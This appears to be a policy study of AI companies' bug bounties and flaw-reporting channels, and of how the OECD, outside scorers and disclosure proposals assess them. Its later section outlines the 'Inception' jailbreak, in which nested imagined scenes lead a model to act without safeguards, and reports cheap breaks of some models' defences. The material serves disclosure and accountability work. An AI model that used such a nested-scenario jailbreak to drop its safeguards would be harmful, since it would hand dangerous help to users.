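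Google gave a similar answer under 1e, writing that it had run its reward programme since November 2010 and had updated it "to specifically clarify and encourage reporting of issues in our AI products". Google had added generative AI to the programme in October 2023, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and most false statements. Readers who didn't know about these exclusions could take "issues in our AI products" to cover more than it did.

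Google answered question 1f with "Yes" and then described domain experts, trusted testers, a $10 million fund for independent safety research and an agreement to share information with other developers. None of these lets uninvited outsiders report flaws. The "Yes" could refer to either half of the question, although the next sentence suggests Google meant the half about experts. Google does have channels for outsiders, so its answer makes the company look less open than it is.

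Amazon's response also does not mention people who find an unsafe answer but are not security experts. It too answered "Yes" to 1f, then listed academic partnerships, industry forums and a network of invited red-teamers. Under 1e, it wrote mostly about detecting attackers, including the "millions of threats" its automated systems deal with each day. Towards the end, it mentioned bounties and disclosure programmes that "encourage and reward security experts to partner with us". Amazon had told the Brennan Center much the same the winter before.

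### Answers that skip the question

Salesforce's response is the clearest example of the problem with putting several questions in one box. In 1e, the company described how it scores its models for bias, privacy and robustness, and why scores alone can mislead, but did not answer the question about incentives. A reader who looked only at 1e would conclude that Salesforce had no bounty or did not want to discuss it.

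In its answer to 1c, about testing models before release, Salesforce reported that it had invested more than $23 million in its bug bounty programme. In its answer to 1f, it wrote that customers, partners and the public could report incidents and vulnerabilities through the bounty programme or a security email address. It also described buttons that let customers mark an AI answer as inaccurate or inappropriate.

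Salesforce is the only one of the six companies to state a sum of money, and it did so in answer to a different question. The sum covers the whole programme, with no separate amount for AI. Under 1c, Salesforce also wrote about encouraging its own employees to report vulnerabilities through the bounty, so it is unclear how much of the money went to outsiders.

Salesforce may have been closer than most to paying for model flaws. It wrote that bounties help catch harms after a launch that earlier testing missed, and that it hosts "ethical bug bounties", which suggests that biased or toxic output might qualify. If the OECD had asked for the scope of each bounty, Salesforce could have briefly explained whether such output qualified and taken credit if it did.

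OpenAI answered 1f by referring readers to its description of red-teaming under 1c, which is mainly about testers the company chooses. Its information on outside reports is instead under 1e, where it listed its disclosure policy, a form for reporting when models "behave in unexpected or unwanted ways", its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, and grants for cybersecurity research.

In April 2025, OpenAI's bounty rewarded security reports, while reports about model behaviour went to the unpaid form. OpenAI mentioned the form and the bounty in the same sentence without explaining this difference. Under 1c, it added that good-faith security researchers could do "responsible red teaming" through the bounty. Since red-teaming usually includes attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model, a reader could easily think that OpenAI paid for jailbreaks.

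A researcher who found a universal jailbreak in April 2025 would have got limited help from these reports in deciding where to send it. Google described a reward programme that excluded such jailbreaks. OpenAI listed a form and a bounty without explaining how to choose between them. Amazon mentioned bounties but not where to find them. Microsoft at least named a portal. This test is a little harsh because the companies were writing for the OECD, not for researchers, but a government official reading the reports would be just as unsure what each programme covers.

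### Anthropic's links

Anthropic's report is the shortest of the six. For both 1e and 1f, it refers readers to the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section of the Transparency Hub, a set of pages on Anthropic's website. It mentions "incentive programs such as bug bounties" but gives no details of who can join, what they can report or what they might earn.

In 36 of the report's 39 answers, Anthropic refers readers to the hub. The exceptions are its "yes" to question 1d and its answers on staff training and on telling users that they are talking to an AI. In Anthropic's filed copy, most of the links lead to the same page about voluntary commitments, where readers have to look for the right section.

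A sensible argument for this is that Anthropic has made overlapping promises to several governments, and one page is less work to keep up to date than several documents that may come to contradict each other. A link can also lead to much more detail than would fit comfortably in a form. Someone interested only in Anthropic might prefer the hub to a 60-page report.

The web pages linked in Anthropic's report can change after the filing date, and the OECD's publication of the links does not preserve what the pages said in April 2025. The report covers the second quarter of 2025, when outsiders could report security vulnerabilities to the company only under a public policy that offered no payment. In May 2026 the company replaced that policy with a public bounty. If Anthropic updates the hub to match, the old report will link to a description of the new programme, and a reader could wrongly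 conclude that the company was paying for public security reports a year before it did.

The filing also omits the most distinctive thing Anthropic was doing at the time, which was paying invited researchers for universal jailbreaks. Few of its competitors did this, and Anthropic was about to open another round. Its filing contains less about outside reporting than Salesforce's does.

### The figures companies chose to give

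The companies were generally willing to give numbers. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside people, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages in total, had tested GPT-4o before its release. Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, and said that one set of changes had cut biased outputs from 69% to 4%. Microsoft said that developers had copied its free red-teaming tool more than 200 times.

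None of the six companies said in its answers to the OECD how many outside reports it had received about its AI systems, how many had led to a change, or how long people waited for a reply. The OECD had not asked for these figures, and companies could reasonably worry that journalists would quote the number of reports without explaining it. A high number might suggest an unsafe product, and a low one might suggest that nobody knew about the channel.

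But such figures need not be secret. Google already publishes an annual review of its reward programmes and referred to the 2024 edition in its answer. A bounty platform has to track reports to pay for them, so most of these companies could probably produce basic counts easily. Agreeing on what to count would be harder. If one company counts each message from a user as a report and another counts only confirmed jailbreaks, their totals will not be comparable.

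### NTT's plain answer

NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, wrote that incentive programmes could be effective for large consumer services but were "not currently implemented due to our focus". Under 1f, it said it would consider later whether it needed continuing outside help to find vulnerabilities. For each project that used a language model to search an organisation's documents, it also planned a help desk where people could report malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.

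NTT's record on this point is weaker than that of any signatory in the table, but its answer is more useful than most. An OECD official could record from it that NTT had no bounty, but would have to look elsewhere to find out what Amazon's or Anthropic's bounty covered. NTT's answer also suggests that organisations will admit to lacking a bounty, so a return to yes-or-no questions would not necessarily deter all of them from responding.

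Some organisations found that much of the form had little relevance to them. TELUS Digital, a Canadian provider of digital services to businesses, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems, according to Bogen and colleagues. Data Privacy and AI, a small German consultancy, used its report to describe how it advises clients. The OECD asked consultancies and model developers the same questions, although in principle the lack of a bounty means something quite different for each.

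### The signatories that did not file

Nineteen of the 26 signatories do not appear in the OECD's list of reports for 2025 or 2026. Nine signed the White House commitments: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. The other ten signed only at Seoul: 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

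Some of these companies could not have filed. In the first round, the OECD accepted reports only from organisations based in its member countries, in countries belonging to the Global Partnership on AI, or in places that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues list 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies this rule excluded, including the United Arab Emirates, where G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based. The Chinese developers 01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu were probably ineligible too, since China is not an OECD member.

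The remaining 14 signatories, including Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Mistral, Samsung and xAI, had no such obstacle but did not submit reports to the OECD. They broke no promise, because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required them to report to the OECD, and the Hiroshima process is voluntary. Some may have published the same information elsewhere, but there are no OECD reports to compare with their programmes. xAI and Meta are among the signatories that exclude model issues or jailbreaks from their bounties.

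Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had joined the task force advising the OECD filed in the first round. These organisations had helped to design the form, so they almost certainly knew about it and understood its purpose. More likely, many saw too little benefit in completing it.

### What the OECD made of the answers

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its analysis of the first 20 reports. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The study describes its insights into risk management, transparency, governance and other subjects as preliminary.

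The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten main findings in a summary of the study, and none concerns bounties or reports from outsiders. The closest finding is that organisations are expanding their plans for handling incidents and becoming more willing to share lessons from failures. Another is that companies commonly work with academics and governments but have less developed relationships with civil society. Both are relevant to third-party reporting, but neither helps establish whether the reporting pledge changed anything.

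The 20 reports to the OECD contained little information about how companies handled outside reporting of flaws. Some mentioned a bounty, though Salesforce's mention was easy to miss. The reports did not include enough detail to determine how many bounties covered model flaws or whether companies replied to people who reported problems.

In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), a commentary for MLex, Frank Hersey noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to their unstructured format. The OECD acknowledged that the reports were sometimes difficult to compare. Participants told it that they wanted clearer guidance, a shared glossary, structured answers, and separate questions for developers and for organisations that use other companies' models.

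The OECD reported that companies objected strongly to being ranked, on the grounds that a ranking could penalise honest answers and discourage organisations from taking part. For example, a crude scoring system might give NTT zero for admitting that it had no bug bounty, while giving a rival full marks for writing only the words "bug bounty".

Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist comparison for a less flattering reason, the fear of exposing gaps in their practices. Companies probably have both motives. The concern about honesty is a reason not to score vague answers, but it does not apply in the same way to asking every company for the scope of its bounty or the number of reports it accepted. The OECD could publish those facts side by side without ranking the companies.

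### What the Brookings study found

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025. They also received 110 responses to a survey of people working in AI and related policy, and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the form. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third linked extensively to outside pages, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers in the same report instead of answering each question separately.

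The organisations' reports differed in scope. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Amazon, for example, limited its report mainly to its Nova family of models, although it sells many other AI services. Amazon's one line on bounties and Microsoft's companywide account therefore may not describe the same kind of thing.

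According to Bogen and colleagues, most answers were general and hard to verify, even the longer ones. Many organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and few gave figures that would let an outsider judge whether a practice worked. The researchers partly blamed the OECD's wording, since many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" without asking how.

The study also notes that some companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail, despite having the staff to provide more. These companies tended to send readers to documents that they published and controlled themselves. This passage does not name Anthropic, but its description of short, uniform answers with outside links fits Anthropic's report well.

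Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors had taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. If these ties influenced the study, they more likely softened its criticism than sharpened it. The survey is weaker evidence than the researchers' review of the reports, because they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Those respondents may have known more about AI governance than most of the people the reports are meant to reach. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail.

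The study contains several recommendations that would improve the answers on outside reporting:

- a mixture of structured and open questions
- more figures
- answers in the report itself, even if a company has to copy them from its website
- a short explanation with every link
- a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor has checked

If these were applied to question 1e, an organisation might simply tick a box to show that it has a bounty, list the kinds of flaw it pays for, and give the number of reports it accepted in the past year. That would be shorter than many existing answers. The researchers warn, however, that demanding too much detail could discourage smaller organisations, so the OECD might want to reserve such questions for large developers.

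The G7 wanted a way to monitor its Code, but the OECD publishes organisations' own accounts of their practices without auditing them. The OECD says on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. It relies on each organisation to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD also offers participants a brand to display, but specifies that the brand neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the Code.

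The six signatories' answers on outside reporting appear to contain no false statements. Their programmes existed, and most did roughly what the companies wrote. But the companies left out important details, above all the programmes' exclusions, and an auditor who checked only whether each statement was true might miss these omissions.

### Version 2.0 and the reports from 2026

In 2026 the OECD introduced a second version of the framework after another pilot. It is open to a wider range of organisations, including those that provide or use AI systems without developing them. Organisations can file at any time, and the OECD will include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

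It is unclear whether version 2.0 separates the questions about incentives and third-party reports. The OECD's background page describes "structured questions" built around the Code's 11 actions and lists incident reporting and information sharing among the subjects. The 2024 pilot also followed the Code action by action, which gave outside reporting its own questions. If the OECD has returned to that design, companies will find it harder to skip the pledge. But the OECD's description does not mention bounties, scope or counts, so version 2.0 may omit all three.

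IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed to an informal task force, led by the OECD, that developed version 2.0 of the form. Companies that fill in a form can give useful advice because they know which questions are confusing, but they also have an interest in avoiding questions they would rather not answer. Microsoft has argued publicly for more consistent measurement because nobody can properly judge progress if every organisation measures it differently. The same argument applies to reports from outsiders.

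Organisations had filed 35 new reports by the end of November 2026, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. The OECD published 31 of them on 2 October. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce filed again, and Cohere filed for the first time. Google probably filed again too, because one American entry in the OECD's list has no company name, and neither does the entry that matches Google's 2025 report.

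Amazon has not filed a second report. Its first appeared at the end of October 2025, and the OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year, so the second is only slightly late.

Most of the growth came from organisations that had made no reporting pledge. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which had none in 2025, including one from RATP, the public transport operator in Paris. Few of these newcomers are likely to build the most capable models. If a passenger found that a transport operator's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the operator might be able to change the chatbot's instructions or take it offline, but only the developer could retrain the underlying model. It would therefore be most useful to ask such organisations whether they pass reports of flaws on to the developer and whether the developer answers.

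## How outside reviewers scored the pledge

Several outsiders have checked the companies' reporting channels and published scores. In February 2024 Adam Jones, working in a personal capacity, read about how each of the fifteen companies that had by then signed the White House commitments took in reports, sent test reports, and gave each company a mark out of 20. He summarised his findings on LessWrong.

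Jones covered both security vulnerabilities and model flaws. For model flaws he used the British government's broad definition, which includes bias and poor performance.

### Who answered the test reports

Google and Nvidia each got a perfect 20, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind each got 18. Jones scored DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separately because it had made its own commitments to the British government. The median was 12, and Stability AI came last with 1.

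A company that only listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17, enough for the top five. Twelve of the fifteen companies scored lower. The scores therefore depend mostly on whether an outsider could find the right address and get a reply, and anything better added at most three points. Jones praised Google for offering bounties for model vulnerabilities and Nvidia for an exceptionally clear and easy-to-use contact point.

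Companies handled security reports much better than reports of model flaws, and those that used one procedure for both tended to score higher. Jones thought companies might have had more practice with security reports or taken them more seriously. The higher scores for companies with a single procedure are some evidence against Google's later argument that jailbreaks should go through product feedback and not to the bounty team. With only fifteen companies, though, the pattern may just mean that companies with large security teams handle both kinds of report well.

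Sending real messages can reveal that a company with a good published policy doesn't read its inbox. But one person's test reports show only how a company behaved on one occasion, and a harmless test doesn't show how it would treat an embarrassing discovery. The result also depends on the channel tested. Google's perfect mark, for instance, doesn't cover the feedback buttons that Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried.

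Jones did not systematically record which companies offered bounties, an omission one of his readers regretted. The White House commitment was a promise to reward reports, and a company can answer every email without paying anyone. His scores are therefore a better guide to whether companies met the British request for working processes than to whether they kept the White House commitment.

### Two tests for one promise

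Wang and colleagues scored companies against the wording of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which had joined after Jones's review. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and other people's analysis. They started with each company's own documents and used an AI search service to find more.

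Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole group then discussed the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at about the rate in the final scores, would agree roughly half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5 for these scores, well below the Edinburgh researchers' figure. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the White House's drafting as a main source of their disagreements, along with the uneven detail in companies' documents.

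Two of the 30 indicators concern outside reporting, one for each route in the commitment. To pass the test for a new bounty, a company had to:

- reward reports of model vulnerabilities and safety issues
- let outsiders take part
- cover its flagship model or system
- publish enough for people to see how the programme worked and how to join

A general bounty for the whole company did not count. The test was easier for a company with an existing bounty, which only had to expand it to AI systems, for instance by adding parts of its flagship model or new categories of vulnerability.

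The table shows these results next to Jones's marks. The overall scores come from the published version of the study, while the answers on bounties come from the full version, where Wang and colleagues give a reason for each answer.

| Company | Jones, out of 20 | New bounty | AI in existing bounty | Outside reporting | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 83% |
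| Anthropic | 13 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| Google | 20 (DeepMind 18) | No | Yes | 50% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 73% |
| Amazon | 6 | No | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| Meta | 14 | No | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| IBM | 5 | No | No | 0% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 20 | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Salesforce | 9 | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 12 | No | No | 0% | 43% |
| Adobe | 6 | No | Yes | 50% | 37% |
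| Inflection | 16 | Yes | No | 50% | 37% |
| Palantir | 5 | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Scale AI | 4 | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Stability AI | 1 | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Apple | – | No | No | 0% | 13% |

Three companies passed both tests, five passed one, and eight passed neither. At one point per test, they earned 11 of a possible 32 points, or 34.4%. The two versions of the study differ slightly on some overall scores, but both give this average and identify outside reporting and the protection of model weights as the two weakest areas.

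The 34.4% average is a poor measure of how many companies kept the promise, because a company that took only one of the two routes did what it promised but scores 50%. By the researchers' evidence, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise and eight showed no sign of having done so. Half is still low for a promise that a company could meet by adding one product to a bounty it already ran.

The overall scores are even less useful for judging this pledge. Outside reporting accounts for two of the 30 indicators, so a company could ignore it and still score 93%. IBM scored above 50% without earning any points for outside reporting.

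The journalist Melissa Heikkilä reached a similar view after questioning the companies directly for a July 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Six of the first seven signatories answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence on outside reporting.

### Why Nvidia has both the best and the worst score

Jones gave Nvidia full marks and Wang and colleagues gave it zero, because the two reviews looked for different things. Jones checked whether someone could report a flaw in a model and get an answer, which they could at Nvidia. Wang and colleagues looked for a documented bounty that covered the company's AI and found no relevant evidence of one. Both scores can be right, because a reporting channel can work well and still, if it is unpaid, satisfy neither route in the White House text.

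A zero from Wang and colleagues means that their search found no sufficient document, and they acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes. This is a serious limit for some of their other indicators, such as those on insider threats, where companies have good reason to keep their practices secret. It matters less for bounties because, as they point out, a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise the reward.

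Adobe's results were nearly the opposite of Nvidia's. Jones gave it 6, but it passed the test for an existing bounty because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator, and to Content Credentials, the labels that record how an image was made. Some of the differences between the scores may come from the ten months between the reviews. Anthropic, for example, opened its bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, too late to count towards its score from Jones.

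Which review is more useful depends on the reader. Jones's marks are more useful to someone who has found that a chatbot scores job applicants unfairly and wants to tell its maker. Someone asking whether a company kept its promise to the White House needs to know about the bounty.

The two reviews agree most closely on the lowest-scoring companies. Jones gave IBM, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scores of 5 or less, and Wang and colleagues gave none of them any points for outside reporting. Because the reviews used quite different methods, these low scores are the most reliable result in either one.

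### Scores that could have gone the other way

OpenAI's full marks are the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for an existing bounty because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues", citing the April 2023 announcement. But OpenAI excluded problems with model output from that bounty. It might still deserve the point because the bounty covered ChatGPT's software. The point for a new bounty is harder to justify, because the researchers' criteria require rewards for model vulnerabilities and safety issues. Without the new-bounty point, the average would fall to 10 out of 32, or 31%. Without both points, it would be 28%.

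Microsoft scored two points and Google one for doing much the same thing. Google earned its point by extending its existing bounty. Microsoft earned one for its new Bing bounty and another for the Copilot bounty that replaced it, because the Copilot bounty follows the terms of Microsoft's existing programmes. Both companies excluded jailbreaks, so their programmes were no different for a researcher who had one to report.

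The researchers also scored two closed bounties differently. They passed Inflection's pilot, which invited security researchers to look for vulnerabilities, but failed Cohere's invitation-only bounty on Bugcrowd because the company had published too little about how the bounty worked. Inflection may have explained its pilot better, but neither scheme would have let an ordinary user claim a reward.

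Apple's zero is also debatable. Apple had added Private Cloud Compute, the servers it built to process AI requests privately, to its bounty, but Wang and colleagues decided this did not count as including AI systems. Someone who broke into those servers might read what people had asked Apple's AI, and OpenAI's bounty covers breaches of this kind, so Apple had a fair case for the point.

Palantir scored zero on outside reporting, although the promise, read strictly, applied only to new models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers gave Palantir full marks for protecting model weights because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models and it had no such weights to protect. They made no similar allowance for outside reporting. The difference can be justified, since the White House text refers to including "AI systems" in existing bounties, and a company can include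 a product built on someone else's model.

The researchers gave Amazon its point based on a bounty page they accessed in May 2025, nearly five months after their cut-off. By then Amazon accepted reports about generative AI, but it may have changed its rules after the cut-off.

Other decisions look sound. Scale AI had put up a prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing models. Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit for this because the prizes were for writing questions rather than disclosing weaknesses. They also rejected Salesforce's claim that its bug bounty met the commitment, since the company had not specified that the bounty covered its AI.

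None of these disputes would change the general picture much, but they show how heavily a company's score can depend on the form of its programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify in future commitments what evidence would count as keeping them, which would have settled most of these cases before scoring began.

### Whether a narrow bounty keeps the promise

In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer that companies had repeatedly failed to meet their commitments, and gave as an example OpenAI's exclusion of issues with its models from its bounty. Jones, who reviewed the company in February, had given it a middling mark, and Wang and colleagues, who stopped collecting evidence in December, later gave it 100%. OpenAI's bounty was much the same at all three times.

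Stein-Perlman was more lenient towards Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose bounties he thought technically met the loosely worded commitment despite their exclusions. It is not obvious why OpenAI should fail by that standard. Its bounty covers ChatGPT's accounts and servers, so it includes an AI system, at least as a security team would use the phrase, which is all the second route requires.

The best argument for treating OpenAI differently from Google is that OpenAI excluded model problems as a category, while Google accepted some. For example, Google paid for reports of prompt injections that harmed another user, which are model vulnerabilities under the British definition. Because Google accepted only some model problems, Jones could praise it for rewarding such reports while Stein-Perlman criticised its exclusions.

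By the end of 2024, eight companies had complied if the promise required only a bounty that involved an AI product. If it required rewarding people for reporting "unsafe behaviors", the only example in the White House text, Anthropic was the only one of the eight whose bounty clearly did so, and Anthropic chose who could take part. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all excluded jailbreaks that get dangerous help from a model, the most obvious kind of unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues' reasons for giving points to Adobe, Amazon and Inflection do not mention unsafe output.

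The generous reading fits the pledge's wording, but it makes the pledge nearly useless for finding model flaws. Stein-Perlman judged that most companies technically met most of their commitments, though often weakly, and that seems right for this pledge.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development without much of the follow-through. He added that poor transparency made this difficult to check. Bounties are easier to check than internal safety tests because companies usually publish what a bounty covers, so a reviewer could read the exclusions and score them.

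Neither Jones nor Wang and colleagues scored scope in this way. Jones's marks don't show whether a company that answered a test message would have paid for a report of a jailbreak. Under Wang and colleagues' criterion for an existing bounty, any added component or category counts, so a company could pass by adding its chatbot's login page. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' rules with recorded harms and found that programmes across the industry are narrowest in scope.

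The scores also leave out legal protection. Wang and colleagues link the low average to the worry that companies' terms deter researchers, and mention in passing that a safe-harbor policy covers Microsoft's Copilot bounty. But neither of their tests gives credit for such a policy, so a company could threaten to sue researchers outside its bounty and still score 100%.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine AI companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. That cutoff was late enough to include OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's public security bounty, but too early for Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme.

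One of the index's 37 indicators is "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities". It belongs to a group of six on risk assessment, along with indicators on dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company on the group as a whole, so there is no separate grade for bounties. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

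| Company | Risk assessment grade | Pledge on outside reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | White House and Seoul |
| OpenAI | C+ | White House and Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | White House and Seoul, through Google |
| Meta | D+ | White House and Seoul |
| xAI | D- | Seoul only |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | Seoul only |
| Mistral | F | Seoul only |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | None |
| DeepSeek | F | None |

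The companies that signed both pledges did better than those that signed only at Seoul, and two companies that signed neither got the same F as Mistral and Z.ai. These differences can't be credited to the pledges, because the leaders are large American companies with established safety or security teams, and five of the six indicators are unrelated to bounties.

In the index's summary, the Future of Life Institute makes only one direct judgement on outside reporting. It lists among Meta's achievements that its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". Two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Meta still excluded jailbreaks and problems with model content. Both could be true if, for example, Meta pays for reports of a security weakness that would let someone steal a dangerous model, but not for reports of a prompt that gets dangerous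 instructions out of one.

### The companies that signed only at Seoul

The index is also useful because it covers xAI, Z.ai and Mistral, three of the ten companies whose whole pledge is the Seoul clause. Wang and colleagues covered only the White House signatories, and Jones covered only the fifteen that had signed by early 2024, so neither included any of the ten. However, the index's grades show little about what the three companies do with a report from outside.

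People who track the Seoul commitments, including METR, have mostly focused on the safety frameworks, which are easier to check because a reviewer can see whether the document exists. A reviewer scoring the clause on outside reporting would first have to decide what counts as an incentive.

The older methods can be applied to xAI, now SpaceXAI, because more is known about its reporting channels. If its security bounty covers its chatbot's software, the company might well pass the test for an existing bounty, as OpenAI did. It would probably score badly by Jones's method, given the automated reply that Barton-Cooper received.

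### How the 2024 scores would look now

Google could gain the most if the companies were scored again. It received no point for a new bounty in 2024 because it had only extended an existing one. Since October 2025 it has run a separate reward programme for AI, which would probably earn the point, since Microsoft's Copilot bounty did. That would raise Google's score from 50% to 100% and the average for all sixteen companies from 34.4% to 37.5%. But the new programme still excludes jailbreaks, so the higher score would not reflect any change for people who find them.

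OpenAI already has the maximum score of 100%, but it now deserves that score much more because its biology bounties and Safety Bug Bounty pay for reports of some model flaws. These programmes address a good part of Stein-Perlman's complaint.

Anthropic has also reached the maximum score. It earned both points in 2024 through invitation-only work on model safety, and it has since opened two programmes to the public. A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish a programme for selected researchers from one open to the public. Jones's method might, because a member of the public could now try more of the company's channels.

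Salesforce might gain a point for the "ethical bug bounties" in its 2025 report to the OECD, though a strict scorer would still want the company to specify which AI systems the bounties cover. Apple might gain one too, since Piao and colleagues counted it among the vendors that had added AI products or flaws to their rules by August 2025. They also counted Nvidia, but new rules would raise its score only if it paid for the reports. If Google, Salesforce and Apple each gained a point, the average would be 14 out of 32, or 44%.

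Jones's marks are harder to update because someone would have to write to the companies again. In a more demanding repeat, the reviewer could send every signatory the same three reports (a security vulnerability, a working jailbreak and a set of biased scores) and record which reports got a human reply, a fix or a payment.

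## Attempts at a common report format and shared channel

A reviewer who sent the same report to every signatory would have to rewrite it for each company's form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, run by companies, government agencies and public databases. It found that OpenAI's security bounty form has four required fields, Anthropic's has five, and Google's has eight or nine. The longest form, from the American research non-profit MITRE, has 53 fields.

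A common standard would have to specify what a report contains, how to grade a flaw, who else hears about it, and when anyone may publish it. Even the contents are hard to specify. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model's version, the finder's location (because laws differ), and how the finder accessed the model (for example, through a website or another company's product). Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Recipients also said they need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the twelve forms include this question.

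### One jailbreak and three inboxes

In early 2025 David Kuzsmar reported a jailbreak called "Inception". The user asks a model to imagine a scene, then a second scene inside the first, in which the model acts as though it has no safeguards. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that almost exactly the same wording worked on eight companies' services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

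Someone who found such a jailbreak today and reported it to only those three companies would have to use OpenAI's unpaid form, Google's feedback button and xAI's safety email address. If OpenAI blocked the jailbreak within a week, Google took two months and xAI never answered, the finder would have no good date for publishing. Publishing right after OpenAI's fix would give attackers a method that still worked against Gemini and Grok, while waiting for xAI could mean never publishing. OpenAI couldn't settle the date either, because it might not know that the other two companies were affected.

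CERT/CC coordinated the real case. It notified OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and xAI on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. That gave the first five companies 50 days to act and xAI 17. CERT/CC couldn't make the companies explain what they did. It wrote that several had made statements and changed their services, but its record contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture.

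Companies' defences have since come to differ more in strength. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A jailbreak may now work on fewer of the top models than "Inception" did. But the gap gives companies another reason to share information, since those with weaker defences could copy ones their competitors already use.

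### The flaw report of March 2025

Researchers had proposed a shared process before CERT/CC handled that case. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that people reported harm from AI ad hoc, and that the field needed its own version of the coordinated disclosure used in software security. In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors turned the idea into a form, the AI Flaw Report, in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

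Longpre and Appel, two of the co-authors, list the form's main fields: the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. The form fills in some fields automatically, and others are optional. For flaws in a model's output, the finder should also measure how often the bad output occurs.

The sample below reports the biased scoring of job applications described earlier, in an invented chatbot.

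| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larkspur 2, web version, standard mode, used from Ireland |
| Timestamps | Tests ran from 3 to 5 March 2026; report sent 6 March |
| Description | The chatbot gives lower scores to the same job application when the applicant's name is common in one ethnic group |
| Steps to reproduce | Paste the attached application, ask for a score out of 100, then repeat in a new conversation with a name from the second list |
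| Frequency | The second name scored lower in 130 of 200 pairs and higher in 70 |
| Policy violated | The company's rule against discrimination in hiring |
| Tags | Bias; employment; needs no malicious user; other chatbots not tested |

The frequency field makes this report usable because a chatbot's scores vary from one conversation to the next, and a single low score doesn't show that the name mattered. If the names made no difference, the second name should score lower in about 100 of the 200 pairs, and a split as lopsided as 130 to 70 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The true rate probably lies between 58% and 72%. After changing the model, the company could rerun the same 200 pairs to see whether the rate had fallen towards 50%.

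The same measure works for jailbreaks. An engineer who tries a prompt once and gets a refusal may close the report, but one who knows that the prompt worked in 30 of 100 attempts will try it again. This partly answers the complaint from Meta and others that AI flaws are hard to reproduce.

The co-authors also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive these reports and pass them to the model developers, training-data suppliers, model-hosting sites, app makers and government agencies that could help. The public would learn of a flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle companies' requests to extend it. In the three-inbox case, only the centre could see that Google was still working on a fix.

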